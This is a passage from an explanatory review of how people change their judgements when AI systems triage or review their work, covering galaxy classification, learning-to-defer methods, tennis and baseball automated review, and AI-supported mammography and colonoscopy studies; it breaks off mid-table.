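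People got 79% of smooth galaxies right when these were rare, compared with 72% in the balanced group, and 86% of non-smooth galaxies when those were rare, compared with 78%. The prevalence effect would have made them miss the rare class more often, so Pesenti and colleagues favour an explanation from research on exams. Students who have answered "C" four times in a row begin to doubt the fourth "C", because they expect the right answers to vary. People who expect a mixture of smooth and non-smooth galaxies might likewise doubt their judgement when nearly everything looks smooth.

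The overall answers fit this. The accuracies in the table imply that people answered "smooth" 57% of the time when 90% of the images were smooth, 47% when half were and 40% when 10% were. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have answered "smooth" 67% of the time in the first group and 27% in the last. Their answers were closer to an even split than their ability to tell the galaxies apart would explain. This lowered their accuracy considerably, since someone who answered "smooth" to every image in the first group would have scored 90%.

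Pesenti and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by examining people's switches from one answer to the other. In the two lopsided groups, but not the balanced one, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. The researchers suggest that long runs made people suspicious, though they describe the analysis as exploratory and not conclusive.

The same pattern could appear even if people paid no attention to their earlier answers. When 90% of the images are smooth, most long runs are of "smooth" answers, so they usually end with a switch to "non-smooth". That switch is usually wrong because so few images are non-smooth. At the accuracies in the table, someone who judged every image independently would be right on about 64% of switches after a single answer, but 43% after a run of five. In the balanced group, both figures would be about 75%. Showing that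 runs matter would require analysing switches to the common answer separately from switches to the rare one.

Another explanation, which Pesenti and colleagues do not discuss, comes from experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, in which people classify things one at a time without being told whether they are right. In the best known, people judge whether coloured dots are blue. As blue dots become rarer, people start to call more of the in-between dots blue, as though their idea of "blue" had widened. If the same thing happened with galaxies, people who rarely saw a smooth one would have called more of the doubtful images smooth, which would also produce the figures in the table. Both explanations predict errors on the common class, so the accuracy figures are evidence against the prevalence effect but don't show which of the two is right. Accuracy did not change across the three blocks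 of 50 images, so whichever effect occurred must have occurred early.

### Why feedback matters

The galaxy result may differ from the work on baggage and mammograms because people got no feedback. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most answers of "nothing there" are correct, and feedback keeps confirming this. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, found the prevalence effect with feedback but no sign of it without.

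In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether professionals react in the same way. They analysed the answers of 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, who judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a possible sign of leukaemia. In each part of the experiment, blasts made up half of the cells at first and 20% later. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast when blasts became rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's willingness to report a blast changed significantly.

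The result without feedback appears to support the fixed-human assumption, because people seem to have judged each cell the same way whatever the mix. But the groups were small, and a fall from 50% to 20% is milder than the fall to 10% in the galaxy study, so Lyu and colleagues could have missed a modest shift.

A criterion that stays the same can also cause problems. People who began with the feedback part learned to be strict about reporting blasts, and they stayed strict after the feedback stopped and half of the cells were blasts again. Professionals who began without feedback were already reluctant to report blasts, perhaps because blasts are rare in their normal work. Lyu and colleagues note that many large hospitals use an automated analyser for the first screening, so technologists see a set of images with more disease in it. A technologist who learned the job on unscreened samples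 might apply her old criterion to this set. Her accuracy on each cell would match the old records, but she would be too strict for a set with so many blasts.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. This might stop them from expecting a balance, but it could bring back the prevalence effect. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who were told at the start of each block how common the target was became reluctant to report it when it was rare, even without feedback. That reluctance would raise overall accuracy in the galaxy task, because most images belong to the common class, but it could lead to more missed patients in a clinic where the rare class is the disease. This would be easy to test by repeating the galaxy experiment with one group that knows the mix and another that gets feedback.

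### A deferral rule that follows the expert's record

Mou and colleagues change the standard rule by letting the expert's accuracy vary during a session. They replace P(m = y | x) with P(mₜ = y | x, Hₜ), where t is the position of the case in the session and Hₜ is the history so far, including whether the expert's earlier answers were right. The system still defers to the expert when this probability is at least as high as the classifier's, but the same image can go to the expert at one point in the session and to the AI at another.

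Mou and colleagues estimate the new term with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward to the next one. At each step, the network receives the current image and whether the expert's last checked answer was correct. If the AI decided the previous case, there is no new answer to check, so the network reuses the last result. They also test a simpler version that uses no history and learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

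Their first test uses everyday photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy follows that of three real online annotators. The first was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply, the second had a short lapse in the middle, and the third declined more gradually. Compared with standard learning to defer, the recurrent network raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% with the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% with the third. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers instead of simulated ones, the gains were similar, although the smallest was no longer statistically significant.

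Most of this gain came from learning the usual course of a session. The network lost at most 0.36 points when it had no information about the expert's recent answers. Those answers helped more when the expert had a sudden lapse that was not in the training data, but they still added no more than 0.58 points. The simpler version with a rule for each position did about as well as the recurrent network. This suggests that a hospital that knew its radiologists tired before lunch could get most of the benefit by using a fixed schedule.

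Few people drift as much as these annotators did. Only 18 of the 2,571 in the dataset lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and Mou and colleagues picked their three from those 18. For chest X-rays, they took the shape of the drift from a study of radiology residents over the working week and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%. At that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they exaggerated it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With that expert, the system's average score rose from 0.792 to 0.836 (guessing would score 0.5). They call this a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

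Changing the deferral rule over time helps only when the expert goes from better than the classifier on some cases to worse, or the other way round. If a radiologist's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on scans that the AI gets right 70% of the time, the radiologist is still better, so the system should keep deferring those scans all day. A system that relies on the expert's past answers also can't detect a recovery if it has stopped deferring because the expert was doing badly, since it gets no new answers to check. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to test whether the expert has improved.

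### A deferral rule that counts the workload

In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, each deferral adds to the person's fatigue, so their system has to account for the later effects of that fatigue.

Suppose a person gets 90% of the first ten cases they handle right and 70% of later ones. A session has ten fairly easy cases, on which the AI is right 85% of the time, followed by ten hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. The standard rule, applied to the person's current accuracy, defers all 20 cases to the person. Compared with using the AI alone, this adds an average of 0.5 correct answers on the easy cases and 1 on the hard ones. If the AI handles the easy cases instead, the person is still fresh for the hard ones, and the average gain is 3 correct answers.

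Zhang and colleagues' method learns to make this kind of trade-off by reinforcement learning, which means trying out decisions and strengthening those that lead to more reward. The system is given the current image and the person's workload so far, and chooses who decides. It earns a point whenever the final answer is right, and automatic penalties keep the number of deferrals between an upper and a lower limit. The training is on-policy, though with a simulated person. In each session, the system runs its current policy on a simulated person with a randomly chosen fatigue curve, so that it learns to work with people it wasn't trained on.

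The table shows results on everyday photographs for three kinds of simulated person. Each method was trained on the same fatigue pattern used to test it. The score is roughly the system's average accuracy across all levels of coverage.

| Simulated person | Best competing method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Tires quickly | 67.4 | 72.4 |

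The system's advantage grows from less than one point to five as the person tires faster, as expected if the advantage comes from managing fatigue. The system still scored 71.7, against 67.5 for the best competitor, when it had not been trained on the specific pattern of rapid fatigue. With a mixture of fatigue patterns, it did best on all four image datasets in the study, by about one to three points.

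Another test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls in an earlier study fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. The method again beat its competitors. But those radiologists read every mammogram themselves, without AI, so the curve can't show whether a radiologist would tire in the same way over 100 deferred mammograms, most of them difficult and separated by pauses while the AI works. Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session, though they acknowledge that harder cases probably demand more effort.

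Neither method would have predicted the galaxy result. All three groups classified 150 images in one session, so a model that uses only workload and position in the sequence would forecast the same accuracy on smooth galaxies for every group. Accuracy actually ranged from 62% to 79%. Mou and colleagues' history of right and wrong answers might show a fall in overall accuracy, but it doesn't include which class the person had been seeing. A rule that allowed for this would need a running count of the classes it had recently deferred, which it could estimate from the classifier's probabilities. It would also need data on how people respond to different mixes, which would have to come from experiments like the galaxy one.

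## Tennis and baseball umpires under automated review

Clinicians and galaxy classifiers received cases that an AI had passed to them. In top-level tennis and baseball, an umpire makes every call first, players challenge some of the calls they disagree with, and a ball-tracking system decides the challenged ones. The players' challenges therefore act as the triage policy. The system takes no cases away from umpires, but they now know that it may overrule them in public.

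The accuracy sum needs a small change for this arrangement. If the tracking system is always right, a wrong decision stands only when the umpire makes a mistake and nobody challenges it:

wrong final decisions = Σ p(x) × (1 − H(x)) × (1 − C(x))

As before, p(x) is the share of calls of kind x and H(x) is the umpire's accuracy on them. C(x) is the chance that a player challenges a wrong call of that kind. The umpire's own accuracy and the accuracy of final decisions can move in opposite directions. Match records often contain only the final decision, so researchers studying umpires have to work out the original calls.

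### Line calls before and after Hawk-Eye

*Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied men's singles tennis matches from 2005 to 2008. In March 2006, professional tournaments began to let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that estimates where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep a challenge if they are right. Television broadcasters were already using Hawk-Eye, so there are records of where balls landed before umpires' calls could be reviewed.

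The data cover 109 matches without review and 589 with it. They give the location of each bounce and the winner of each point, but not the umpires' calls, which the researchers inferred from how play continued. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, for example, the umpires must have called it in. For matches with review, the researchers used records of challenges to restore the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. They assessed each crew of up to ten officials as a whole because the data don't show who made each call.

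Before review, umpires were wrong on 13.9% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Under review, that rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%. The fall is not statistically significant once the researchers account for differences between points and matches. But among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the error rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, or 34%, which is statistically significant.

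The reason is that umpires called more close balls in. Of the balls that landed within 20 mm of a line, on either side, they called 42.8% in before review was introduced and 49% in under review. So they made more mistakes on balls that were just out and fewer on balls that were just in. On balls between 20 and 100 mm from a line, which are easier to judge, their error rate fell by about two percentage points. This suggests that they were paying more attention, though that may not have helped much on the closest balls.

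The shift also depended on the type of shot and the stage of the tournament. Mistakes rose by 7.3 points overall on serves within 20 mm of a line, while the slight fall on other shots at that distance was not significant. The change was clearest in the early rounds, where tournaments use more part-time officials, and was not significant from the quarter-finals on. Almog and colleagues take this as a sign that less skilled umpires adjust more. They found no similar difference between major and minor tournaments, which makes it less likely that the higher stakes of late rounds explain the result.

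The study compares different tournaments before and after the change, so something else could have altered umpires' calls. But a general improvement in umpiring would not have increased mistakes on one side of the line. An official involved in introducing Hawk-Eye told the researchers that the pool of umpires had stayed much the same and that nobody had instructed them to call more balls in.

### The cost of being overruled

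Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a successful challenge. If the umpire calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point. If the umpire calls a ball out and it was in, play has already stopped and can't resume from the same position. The umpire must then decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replays the point or awards it to the challenger, which often angers one of the players.

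The researchers used a model of umpires' attention to estimate the penalty for being overruled. In the model, an umpire who concentrates harder gets more information about where the ball landed, and the effort required is proportional to the information gained. The umpire then chooses how sure to be before calling a ball in or out. A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and a wrong call that stands is worth 0. A wrong call that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c, where c is the penalty for being overruled. If c is 0, the umpire cares only that the right decision stands. If c is −1, being corrected is as bad as making a mistake that nobody corrects, and below −1 it is worse.

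The researchers first estimated the cost of attention from the calls made before review, then held it fixed and found the penalties that would explain the calls made under review. The penalty was about −0.90 for wrongly calling a ball in and −1.37 for wrongly calling it out. On a scale where a correct call is worth 1 and an uncorrected mistake is worth 0, an overturned "in" call is worth about 0.10, which is not significantly different from an uncorrected mistake. An overturned "out" call is worth −0.37. The gap between a correct call and a wrong "out" call therefore grew from 1 to 1.37, which is why the researchers estimate that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly stopping play.

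The 37% increase applies to mistakes that Hawk-Eye overturns. Players challenged about 45% of wrong "out" calls, so the average cost of such a call, challenged or not, rose by only about 17%.

The model treats any unexplained change in umpires' calls as a penalty, so its estimates could reflect embarrassment, a wish to avoid an argument, or a sensible view that it is better to keep play going because Hawk-Eye can fully correct a wrong "in" call. The gap between the penalties for wrong "out" and wrong "in" calls probably comes from the trouble of restarting play, since both kinds of correction appear on the same big screen. But the penalty for wrong "in" calls suggests that umpires also dislike being overruled when the correction is simple. Otherwise they would have been nearly as satisfied with a corrected mistake as with a correct call.

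### What a forecast from the old calls would have missed

A tournament organiser could have forecast the effect of Hawk-Eye by starting with the mistakes umpires made before review and subtracting those that players would challenge. The table shows this forecast, using the challenge rates that Almog and colleagues later observed, about 45% for wrong "out" calls and 42% for wrong "in" calls. Several of the other figures are calculated from the rates they report.

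| Where the ball landed | Umpires' mistakes before review | Umpires' mistakes under review | Final mistakes, as forecast | Final mistakes under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 mm of a line | 13.9% | 12.8% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Out by less than 20 mm | 25% | 33% | 15% | 20% |
| In by less than 20 mm | 40% | 36% | 22% | 20% |

Final decisions improved in every row, even where the umpires' own calls got worse. Over all close balls, the forecast is only 0.6 points too high. For balls just out, it is about five points too low because it assumes that umpires would keep calling them as before. An organiser who checked only the overall rate would conclude that this assumption had worked well.

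The figures for the closest balls are based on the assumption that players challenge mistakes on them as often as on balls within 100 mm of the line. Those mistakes are probably harder for players to see too, so players may challenge fewer of them. If players had challenged fewer than about a quarter of the wrong calls on balls just out, final decisions on those balls would have been worse than before Hawk-Eye.

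The shift towards calling balls in took more than a year to appear in full, so a forecast updated with data from the new system's first few tournaments would still have underestimated the shift.

### Baseball's first season of challenges

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike or a ball. It is a strike if it passes through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base, which is called a walk. In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a tracking system confirms the umpire's call.

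*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes seven years of trials that included full automation, in which the system calls every pitch. The league did not adopt full automation. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation.

Over the first full season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

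Before the season, Davy Andrews forecast in FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* that challenges would remove 2.1 mistakes per game, close to the roughly 2.3 calls per game that the system actually overturned. He started from the 2025 season, when umpires got a record 92.8% of calls right and made about 10.9 mistakes per game. He assumed about four challenges per game, as in the highest minor league, and a success rate of 52.2%, as in spring training. Under those assumptions, the accuracy of final decisions would rise to 94.2%.

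But the forecast of 94.2% also assumed that umpires would make the same calls as in 2025. The number of overturned calls doesn't show whether they did, since umpires could have made nine or 11 mistakes per game and still had 2.3 corrected.

### A smaller strike zone, but no sharper

To find out whether umpires had changed, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 24 August 2026. They restored the umpire's original call wherever a challenge had succeeded. For pitches near each edge of the zone, they then fitted a curve:

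chance of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how many inches inside the edge the pitch passed, and is negative for pitches outside. The umpire is equally likely to call a ball or a strike where d = −α, so α measures how far the umpire's own boundary lies outside the edge. σ measures how gradually calls change from balls to strikes around that boundary, so a smaller σ means more consistent calls. α and σ correspond roughly to the criterion and sensitivity that Caruso and colleagues distinguished in visual search.

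Baseball umpires' calls had been changing for years, so Lee and colleagues extended the 2015 to 2025 trend by one season and compared the 2026 calls with that prediction. The called zone was smaller than predicted at the bottom and both sides, but not at the top. σ was close to its trend at all four edges, so umpires had moved their boundary but were no better than predicted at telling which side of it a pitch was on. Tennis umpires similarly called more of the closest balls in, while their ability to tell which of those balls were in hardly changed.

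The researchers also counted mistakes on pitches within three inches of the strike zone's edge. They found a large drop in strikes called on pitches outside the zone, but no consistent change, across six types of pitch, in balls called on pitches inside it.

| Type of pitch | Outside pitches called strikes, 2015–25 average and 2026 | Inside pitches called balls, 2015–25 average and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
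| Four-seam fastball | 41.9%, 25.0% | 15.3%, 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5%, 29.2% | 14.3%, 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8%, 20.2% | 13.3%, 18.1% |

For changeups, the smaller strike zone did lead to a statistically significant rise in strikes wrongly called balls. Overall mistakes still fell for every type of pitch, by 16% to 29%.

Umpires used to call a smaller, more favourable strike zone for batters who had been selected for several All-Star Games than for other batters, and this difference narrowed in 2026. But they still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when the batter had two strikes and no balls. Because the called zone had shrunk overall, the zone at three balls and no strikes was now closer to the official one, but the zone at two strikes and no balls could be even further inside it.

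### Other reasons for the change

In 2026, baseball umpires faced automated review, and the league also changed the strike zone they were supposed to call. The rulebook zone is a three-dimensional space above the plate, from just below the batter's knee to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

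Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 rectangle and added a term to the model for differences between the official zones. This helps separate the effect of the new zone definition from a change in how umpires judge pitches. But the new definition and the challenges began at the same time for every umpire, and the researchers warn that either or both could explain the change. Their counts of mistakes are harder to interpret than their boundary estimates, because many of the "mistakes" before 2026 are calls that conflict with a zone not yet in use.

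Umpires had also begun to call a smaller strike zone before challenges were introduced. According to FanGraphs, the league tightened its grading of umpires in 2025 by reducing the margin of error it allowed them around the edges of the zone. Umpires then called more balls both inside and outside the zone, so they became more accurate on pitches outside it, but their accuracy inside it fell by 1.7 points, the largest of four consecutive annual falls.

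A straight trend line may not account for a sudden change like this. When a line is fitted to 11 equally weighted seasons, only about 36% of a jump in the last season carries over into the forecast for the next. If umpires shrank the zone in 2025 because of the new grading and then changed nothing, the 2026 zone would still be smaller than forecast by about 64% of the 2025 change, and review would appear to have caused the difference.

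Players adapted too. The Associated Press' *Walks and game time up through 1st month of MLB's robot umpires* (2026) reported that in the first full month, walks rose 7.3% from a year earlier and the share of pitches in the zone fell from 50.1% to 47.3%. Some of that fall may come from measurement, because the league's tracking data had switched to the new zone. Batters also swung less often early in the season, at 46.2% of pitches compared with at least 47.2% in each of the previous five seasons, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* (2026).

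If pitchers miss the zone more often and batters swing less, walks will rise even if umpires call every pitch as before. The increase in walks is weak evidence about umpires. The increase was also shrinking by the end of April, when walks averaged 6.98 per game over ten days, compared with 6.8 through the previous April. The Houston manager, Joe Espada, said after the season that batters had become more selective and forced pitchers to throw more in the zone. Lee and colleagues' boundary estimates are less affected by this problem because they compare calls on pitches in the same location.

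It is harder to tell whether baseball umpires changed their calls to avoid being overruled. Baltimore's manager, Craig Albernaz, thought they did, saying that nobody wants to be "embarrassed at their job". Tennis umpires had a reason to prefer one kind of mistake because the two kinds had different consequences, but in baseball a successful challenge usually just changes a ball to a strike or the reverse. Baseball umpires had also been calling a larger strike zone than the automated one, so they would have called a smaller zone whether they were trying to avoid being overruled or simply following the new definition. A season with the new zone but no challenges could have separated these two explanations.

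### After an overturned call

Lee and colleagues also compared umpires' later calls in the same game, near the same edge of the zone, after the system had overturned a challenged call and after it had upheld one. When the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires then called a slightly larger zone at that edge. When it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to call a smaller one, but this result is not statistically significant. There was no clear change at the other three edges or in the consistency of the calls.

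At the start of the umpire's next game, before any new call was overturned, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. The estimates are imprecise, so they could have missed a small one. Still, there is no sign here that single corrections add up to the season-long change in the zone.

Even the effect within a game may be partly an artefact. The analysis counts calls as "after" a ruling only from the next pitch on, so the challenged call counts as "before" unless the researchers removed it. An overturned ball is a strike that the umpire missed. Because each edge had only about eight calls per game, one such mistake would make the umpire's earlier zone look too small, and a return to normal would then look like a response to the correction. This false effect would appear only at the challenged edge and would vanish by the next game, as the observed effect did. Repeating the analysis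 without the challenged pitches would show how much of the effect remains.

### Which mistakes players challenge

Players did not challenge many clear mistakes, even when they had challenges available. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the distance, and the fielding side challenged it 31% to 65% of the time. Catchers have a good view from directly behind the plate, which may explain part of the difference, but Lee and colleagues could not separate this from other reasons.

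Players can't see the exact measurements that decide a challenge. The researchers therefore built one model that predicted the chance of an overturned call from the pitch's exact location, and another that used only the information players had at the time. Players' challenges followed the second model's predictions much more closely. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference.

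Players also seem more willing to risk a failed challenge when the stakes are higher. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) shows that, by about mid-June, players had won 59% of challenges on the first pitch to a batter, but only 38% when the batter had three balls and two strikes and 41% with runners on every base. A player who stands to gain more from a challenge can reasonably accept a lower chance of success, so C(x) depends on the state of the game as well as the size of the mistake.

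Players were still changing how they used challenges after the regular season. Teams challenged more often in the playoffs, and batters won a larger share of their challenges, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026). A forecast of final decisions in the playoffs based on regular-season challenge rates would therefore have used an outdated C(x), even if umpires had kept calling the same zone.

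## Cancer screening with AI, in forecasts and in clinics

A radiologist who clears a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer, whereas a tracking system can show within seconds that an umpire was wrong. That delay is one reason to forecast from old readings, whose outcomes are already known. Mammography now has both such forecasts and results from large live programmes. In colonoscopy, researchers have also measured how doctors perform after the AI is switched off again.

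### A forecast from stored mammograms

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, many of them at Google and DeepMind, introduced a deferral system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023). An existing AI model gives each new scan a confidence score, and CoDoC uses that score to decide whether to accept the model's reading or defer to clinicians.

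CoDoC learns when to defer to clinicians from stored cases that include the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. As Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer* explains, it learns how the relative accuracy of model and clinician varies with the score. The simplest version follows the standard rule for deferring, except that it compares accuracy by score rather than by case. Suppose that on stored scans with very low scores the model was right 99.8% of the time and the clinicians 99%, while on scans with middling scores the model was right 85% of the time and the clinicians 92%. CoDoC would then accept the model's reading when the score is very low and defer to the clinicians when it is middling.

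The forecast for breast screening was that CoDoC would produce 25% fewer false positives than a UK programme in which two readers judge each scan and an arbitration step settles disagreements. It would miss no more cancers and would cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. A programme that wrongly recalled 40 healthy women in every 1,000 would wrongly recall 30 instead, and its clinicians would read roughly 340 scans instead of 1,000.

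For each deferred scan, the forecast uses the decision that clinicians had made in the ordinary programme, much as Farzaneh and colleagues did with chest X-rays. But those clinicians had read every scan, and most were plainly healthy. With CoDoC, they would read only about a third of the scans and might know that the AI had deferred these to them. Cancer would probably be more common in that third, and the prevalence effect suggests that this would make clinicians more willing to report it. The forecast does not account for these differences. Google DeepMind (2023) itself describes the settings as "hypothetical".

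### German radiologists and the "normal" tag

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study inside Germany's national screening programme. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. As usual in Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a conference for discussion.

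The AI tagged examinations as "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. It also had a "safety net" for examinations it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The remaining examinations got neither a tag nor an alert. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged "normal".

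Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer or their ordinary one. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through the AI-supported viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

This freedom of choice biased the comparison between the groups. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The AI group therefore had a larger share of examinations tagged normal (59.4%, against 53.3% in the control group) and fewer cancers to find. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without.

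This is a change in case mix, and reweighting can correct for it. Among examinations without the normal tag, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. Reweighting the groups to have the same proportion of tagged examinations gives overall rates of about 6.9 and 5.6. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists involved as well as the tag, and got 6.7 and 5.7, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). To test the method, they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. However, the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

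Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 for the rest. The tag may have made people read faster, but plainly healthy images may take less time even without a tag. The researchers could time readings only in the AI group, so they could not separate these explanations.

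### Swedish radiologists reading alone

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI reduced the number of readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. They did this after the mammogram, so radiologists could not choose which examinations went to which group.

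The AI gave each examination in its group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to reveal the AI's marks on the image only after their own reading. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

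| | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 17.9% | 14.9% | 30% | 26% |

The PRAIM figures are adjusted. In both studies, the rise in cancers found is statistically significant, but the difference in recalls is not. Swedish radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 they made without it.

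Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, about 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive.

A better test is how many cancers appear between screening rounds in women whose mammogram was cleared. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final MASAI results, with 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, the trial's limit for calling AI-supported screening no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in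 both groups. This is strong evidence for the Swedish arrangement as a whole. PRAIM has no equivalent figures yet.

### Whether the radiologists read as before

PRAIM and MASAI both compare AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading rather than with a forecast for the same system, but some of their designers' expectations can be checked against the results. In PRAIM, the German study, the software's developers used stored data to set thresholds that would tag 60% of examinations as normal, and in use it tagged 56.7%. The design of MASAI, the Swedish study, implied about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a cut of 45%, and the actual cut was 44.2%. But both quantities depend mostly on the AI's scores, so they would be just as easy to predict even if the radiologists' behaviour had changed completely.

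*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an NHS study, first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the AI on 9,266 cases at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the stored ones that the AI's threshold had to be reset. The live run therefore revealed an error in the forecast of the AI's performance, but it could not test the forecast of radiologists' behaviour, because no radiologist was responding to the AI.

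A live programme can produce good results even if radiologists read differently than before. There is a hint of this in PRAIM. Radiologists found 20 cancers in the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, and 25 in the 107,164 tagged normal in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group, so 16 may have gone unnoticed. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which is enough to hide a loss of 16 in the overall results.

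The hint is weak because the counts are small, the difference is borderline statistically significant, and the calculation doesn't adjust for which radiologists used the AI. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination might also have switched to the ordinary viewer, so that the cancer was counted in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more women with tagged examinations than those in the control group (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which doesn't look like complacency.

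In MASAI, several things changed for radiologists at once. They usually read each mammogram alone, knew the risk score, and could check the AI's marks before finishing. They might have been more careful because they were working alone, or less careful when the score was low. The trial measured the combined effect, which is what a hospital most needs to know, but its results don't show what would happen under a different division of work.

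That matters for proposals to let AI handle some examinations alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, while recalls would have been 15% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher than without AI. The calculation assumes that people would read the remaining examinations as they did before, even though about 14 in 1,000 of these would show cancer, compared with six in 1,000 previously.

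The 16 Swedish radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, and most of the German radiologists also read for both groups. If regular work with AI changes how people read without it, the change would affect the control groups too, so neither comparison could detect it.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for that kind of change at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

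In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It was then switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

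| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
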